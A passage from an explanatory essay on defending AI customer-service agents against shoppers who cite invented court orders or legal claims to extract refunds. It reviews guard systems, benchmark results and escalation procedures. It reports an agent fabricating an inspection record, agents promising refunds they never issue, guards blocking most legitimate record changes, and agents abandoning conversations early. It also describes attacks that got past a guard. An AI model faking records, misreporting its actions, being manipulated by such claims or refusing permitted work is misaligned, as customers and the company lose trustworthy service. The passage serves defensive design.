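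Kang and colleagues found the opposite about honest customers. In their tests, Tool-Guard blocked more than 70% of the calls that would have changed a record, and the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four attempts fell from 72% to 58%. A model wrote the code for their version, while Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and confirmed before the experiment that it blocked none of the permitted actions. The quality of the rules probably explains much of the difference, though the two tests also used different imaginary businesses.

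A shop that used the paired score for legal claims would have to count transferring a customer who has a real court order as a success.

### What a record can settle

A fixed check can only compare a claim with the company's existing records. Some legal claims pass easily, while others have no record to be compared with.

| Customer's claim | Record that could settle it | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
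| A court ordered this refund | A note from the legal department | Pay if the note is there, otherwise refer the claim |
| The legal department has approved it | The same note | The same |
| A regulator recalled this lamp | The company's list of recalled products | Apply the recall procedure if the lamp is listed |
| I'm within the legal period for cancelling | The delivery date | Start the cancellation if the date fits |
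| The lamp arrived faulty | Usually none | Follow the procedure for faulty goods |
| I'll sue if you refuse | None needed | Apply the ordinary refund rule |

If the note is missing, nobody with the authority to check has approved the payment. That is enough reason for the agent to withhold it, even though a court may have ruled.

A check can also work as designed and still accept a lie if its rule relies on what the customer said. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the rules for a shop use the state of each order, but the rules for an airline use the passenger's stated reason for cancelling. An invented illness would satisfy one of these airline rules.

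The same weakness can arise less obviously if the agent fills in the record itself, as Mistral-Large-3 did when it recorded an inspection of a damaged sofa that no technician had made. If the refund tool had a field for a legal reason, an agent that believed the shopper would write "court order" in it, and a check for a legal reason would pass. Only the legal department should be able to write the note that the check reads.

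Hashemi Rad and colleagues identified two attacks that their version of Tool-Guard couldn't stop. In one, the agent sends a password reset to an address on the account, although the customer has said they can no longer open that inbox. In the other, the agent refunds an item without requiring its return. The account already holds a matching approval, and only the conversation shows that the customer wants to keep the item. A reviewer that reads the conversation could catch both, so a company might combine the two defenses, using fixed rules for dates, cards and approvals and a reviewer for the few rules that depend on what someone said.

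Neither defense checks what the agent promises. Kang and colleagues note that an agent could tell a customer a refund is coming without calling the refund tool. After the Air Canada ruling, a company can't assume such a promise is harmless. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system that tracks unfinished steps throughout a conversation instead of waiting for a tool call. A shop could use something similar to require a referral as soon as a customer mentions a court, before the agent says anything about paying.

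### Limits on what the agent can do

A company can also remove the dangerous option. If the shop's refund tool accepts only an order number and takes the card from the order record, the agent can't send money to a new card, no matter how convincing the shopper's story is. This is safer than giving the agent a tool that accepts any card and a policy against refunding to new ones. The few customers whose old card no longer works would then need help from someone with a different tool.

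*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a broader version of this idea, in which an agent's role determines the tools it can use. On an easy customer-service task, restricting the tools did not by itself make agents follow the policy better. The restriction is still useful because it limits the damage from a bad decision.

The company can require a specific approval for actions that an agent sometimes needs to take. In one of the test settings in *LEANGUARD* (2026), every effect of a tool call needs an exact grant from a trusted part of the system. Sensitive changes also need an independent review of their contents and a new, single-use confirmation. Under these rules, an approval to refund $400 on order 123 would not cover a larger sum, another order or a second payment.

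A code sent to the email address on file stops a stranger from taking over the account, but the shopper with the invented court order would pass this check because they are the real account holder. The company's legal department, rather than the shopper, should confirm a payment outside the policy.

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists human confirmation of high-impact changes, rules written as code, and permanent logs of tool calls among the common safeguards. Logs would help a shop notice if 50 customers cited court orders in one week, though they don't prevent a false refund.

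### Does escalation only move the lie?

Referring the claim to a person may just give the shopper someone else to deceive. People at Discord, AT&T and a Rhode Island bank all believed false stories. A support worker who takes over the chat may see the same order record as the agent, knows no more about the court, and may be more worried about being blamed for ignoring the court.

The available checks depend on who receives the claim. A legal department can call the court, where staff can usually confirm whether a case exists, who the parties are and what the judge ordered. Many courts also publish this information online. The department should find the telephone number itself, because a forged judgment can include a false one. It can also search its own files for earlier papers in the case and check whether the company has already paid.

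Checking with the court works because the court keeps its own record, which the shopper doesn't control. The companies that received forged emergency requests had no such record to consult. Escalation protects a company only if the next person can check the claim against a better source. Otherwise, it delays the response and gives the requester a second chance to deceive the company.

The agent can weaken the check by how it passes the claim on. If it writes "customer has a court order for $400" in its summary, a busy colleague may assume the agent has verified this. It is safer to write that the customer claims to have an order, that the agent hasn't verified it, and that the refund would break two rules. The agent should also quote the customer's words.

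A legal department that receives hundreds of empty claims may stop checking them carefully, and some defenses make this more likely. In a harder version of *TACT-Bench*, where a demanding customer made an honest request before attacking, Claude Opus 4.8 handed 19 conversations to a human before the attack began when Policy-Guard reviewed its calls, compared with one when it had no defense. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the number rose from two to 29. Hashemi Rad and colleagues excluded these conversations from the failure rate, so part of Policy-Guard's apparent benefit in that test came from agents giving up early. A shop can limit referrals by sending the legal department only claims that a court or regulator has already decided something, and handling ordinary threats to sue under its usual refund rule.

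### How genuine demands reach a company

Companies have channels for court papers. American states require corporations to name a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal documents for them. In Britain, people can serve papers at a company's registered office. These addresses are public, so a customer who has sued the company has probably used one already. The customer may still turn to the chat after winning, because it is the easiest way to reach the company. An agent that treats every such message as fraud would make it needlessly hard for an honest customer to get the judgment carried out.

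Requests for personal data are different because they can be valid when made in a customer service chat. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office says in its guidance that people can ask any part of an organization, in speech or writing, and don't have to name the law. The agent should therefore record the request and its date even if another department will answer it.

The strictness of the identity check should depend on what the company already knows and on the harm a wrong disclosure could do. The British guidance tells organizations not to ask for more proof when the person's identity is already obvious. The European Data Protection Board's final guidelines, adopted in 2023, treat demanding a copy of an identity document as inappropriate unless strictly necessary. A login or a message to the address on file will often be enough, and these were also among the strongest checks in Pavur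 and Knerr's experiment. Under the British guidance, if the organization has reasonable doubts and promptly asks for proof, its time to respond doesn't start until the proof arrives, so an employee or agent can withhold the data until then without missing the deadline.

Under California's privacy regulations, matching two pieces of information may be enough to verify someone without an account who asks what categories of information a business holds. If the person asks for the information itself, the regulations suggest matching three pieces and obtaining a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. The declaration puts a liar at risk of prosecution. Matching is a weaker safeguard because an impostor may know all three facts, as Pavur did after the first wave of letters.

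An agent can usually handle a statutory refund claim without the legal department. To cancel an online purchase within the legal period, a British customer only has to say so clearly, which can be done in a chat message. The agent should then check the delivery date and start the return. If a customer reports a fault, the agent should begin the procedure for faulty goods, which might involve a photograph, a return or an inspection. Once a British shop agrees that it owes a refund for faulty goods, it has 14 days to pay. The agent does not have to decide whether the customer has quoted the law correctly, and should give the same treatment to a customer who never mentions the law.

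### The $400 refund under a sound procedure

Suppose the shopper writes that a court has ordered the refund, that the money must go to a new card today, and that the court will otherwise fine the shop $20,000. The agent looks up the order and finds that the return period has ended and that the record contains no note from the legal department.

The agent begins by acknowledging the claim without accepting or disputing it. It can say that it understands the shopper is reporting a court order and that the company's legal department handles such orders. It shouldn't call the shopper a liar, say that the order is invalid, or say that the law doesn't entitle the shopper to a refund, because it has no basis for any of these claims.

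The agent also doesn't promise a refund. "We'll refund you once this is sorted out" could suggest that the shop has accepted the debt, whereas "The legal department will check the order and reply to you" commits the shop only to something it can do. The agent should add that it can't issue a refund in the chat, so that an honest customer doesn't wait for one.

The agent takes no action that would be hard to reverse. A payment to an unknown card is the obvious example, but changing the email address on the account could be just as harmful if the person in the chat isn't the customer. The agent could take safer, reversible steps, such as keeping the case open or, if the company's rules allow it, pausing a late fee until the legal department replies.

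Next, the agent gives the shopper the legal department's published address and opens a referral. It asks for the court, case number, company named in the order and ruling date, all of which a person with a real order can copy from the document. If the shopper has a copy of the order, the agent accepts it but forwards it as unverified. It then sends a confirmation with a reference number to the email address on file.

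Finally, the agent records the deadline exactly as the shopper stated it and marks the referral as urgent. The deadline may be invented, and it doesn't give the agent permission to pay, but recording it does no harm and lets a person with the right authority decide whether to call the court that afternoon.

If the court confirms the order, the legal department checks that the shop hasn't already paid, then either pays as the order requires or adds a note to the record authorizing the agent to do so. The honest shopper has lost a few minutes and perhaps two days. Two days' interest on $400 at 8% a year is about 18 cents. The shopper keeps every right they had before the chat, including the right to ask the court to enforce the order.

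If the court has no such case, the shopper has gained nothing. A more elaborate story or a new chat wouldn't have helped, because no copy of the agent would release the money without the missing note, even if it believed the story. The shopper has also given a false case number to a company's lawyers, in writing and from an account in the shopper's own name.

The procedure treats honest customers fairly only if someone answers the referral. A shop that sent court orders to an unread inbox would be protected against false claims, but an honest customer would have to go back to court for $400 that the shop already owed. The legal department therefore needs a deadline for replying, and the customer needs a way to check what happened to the claim.
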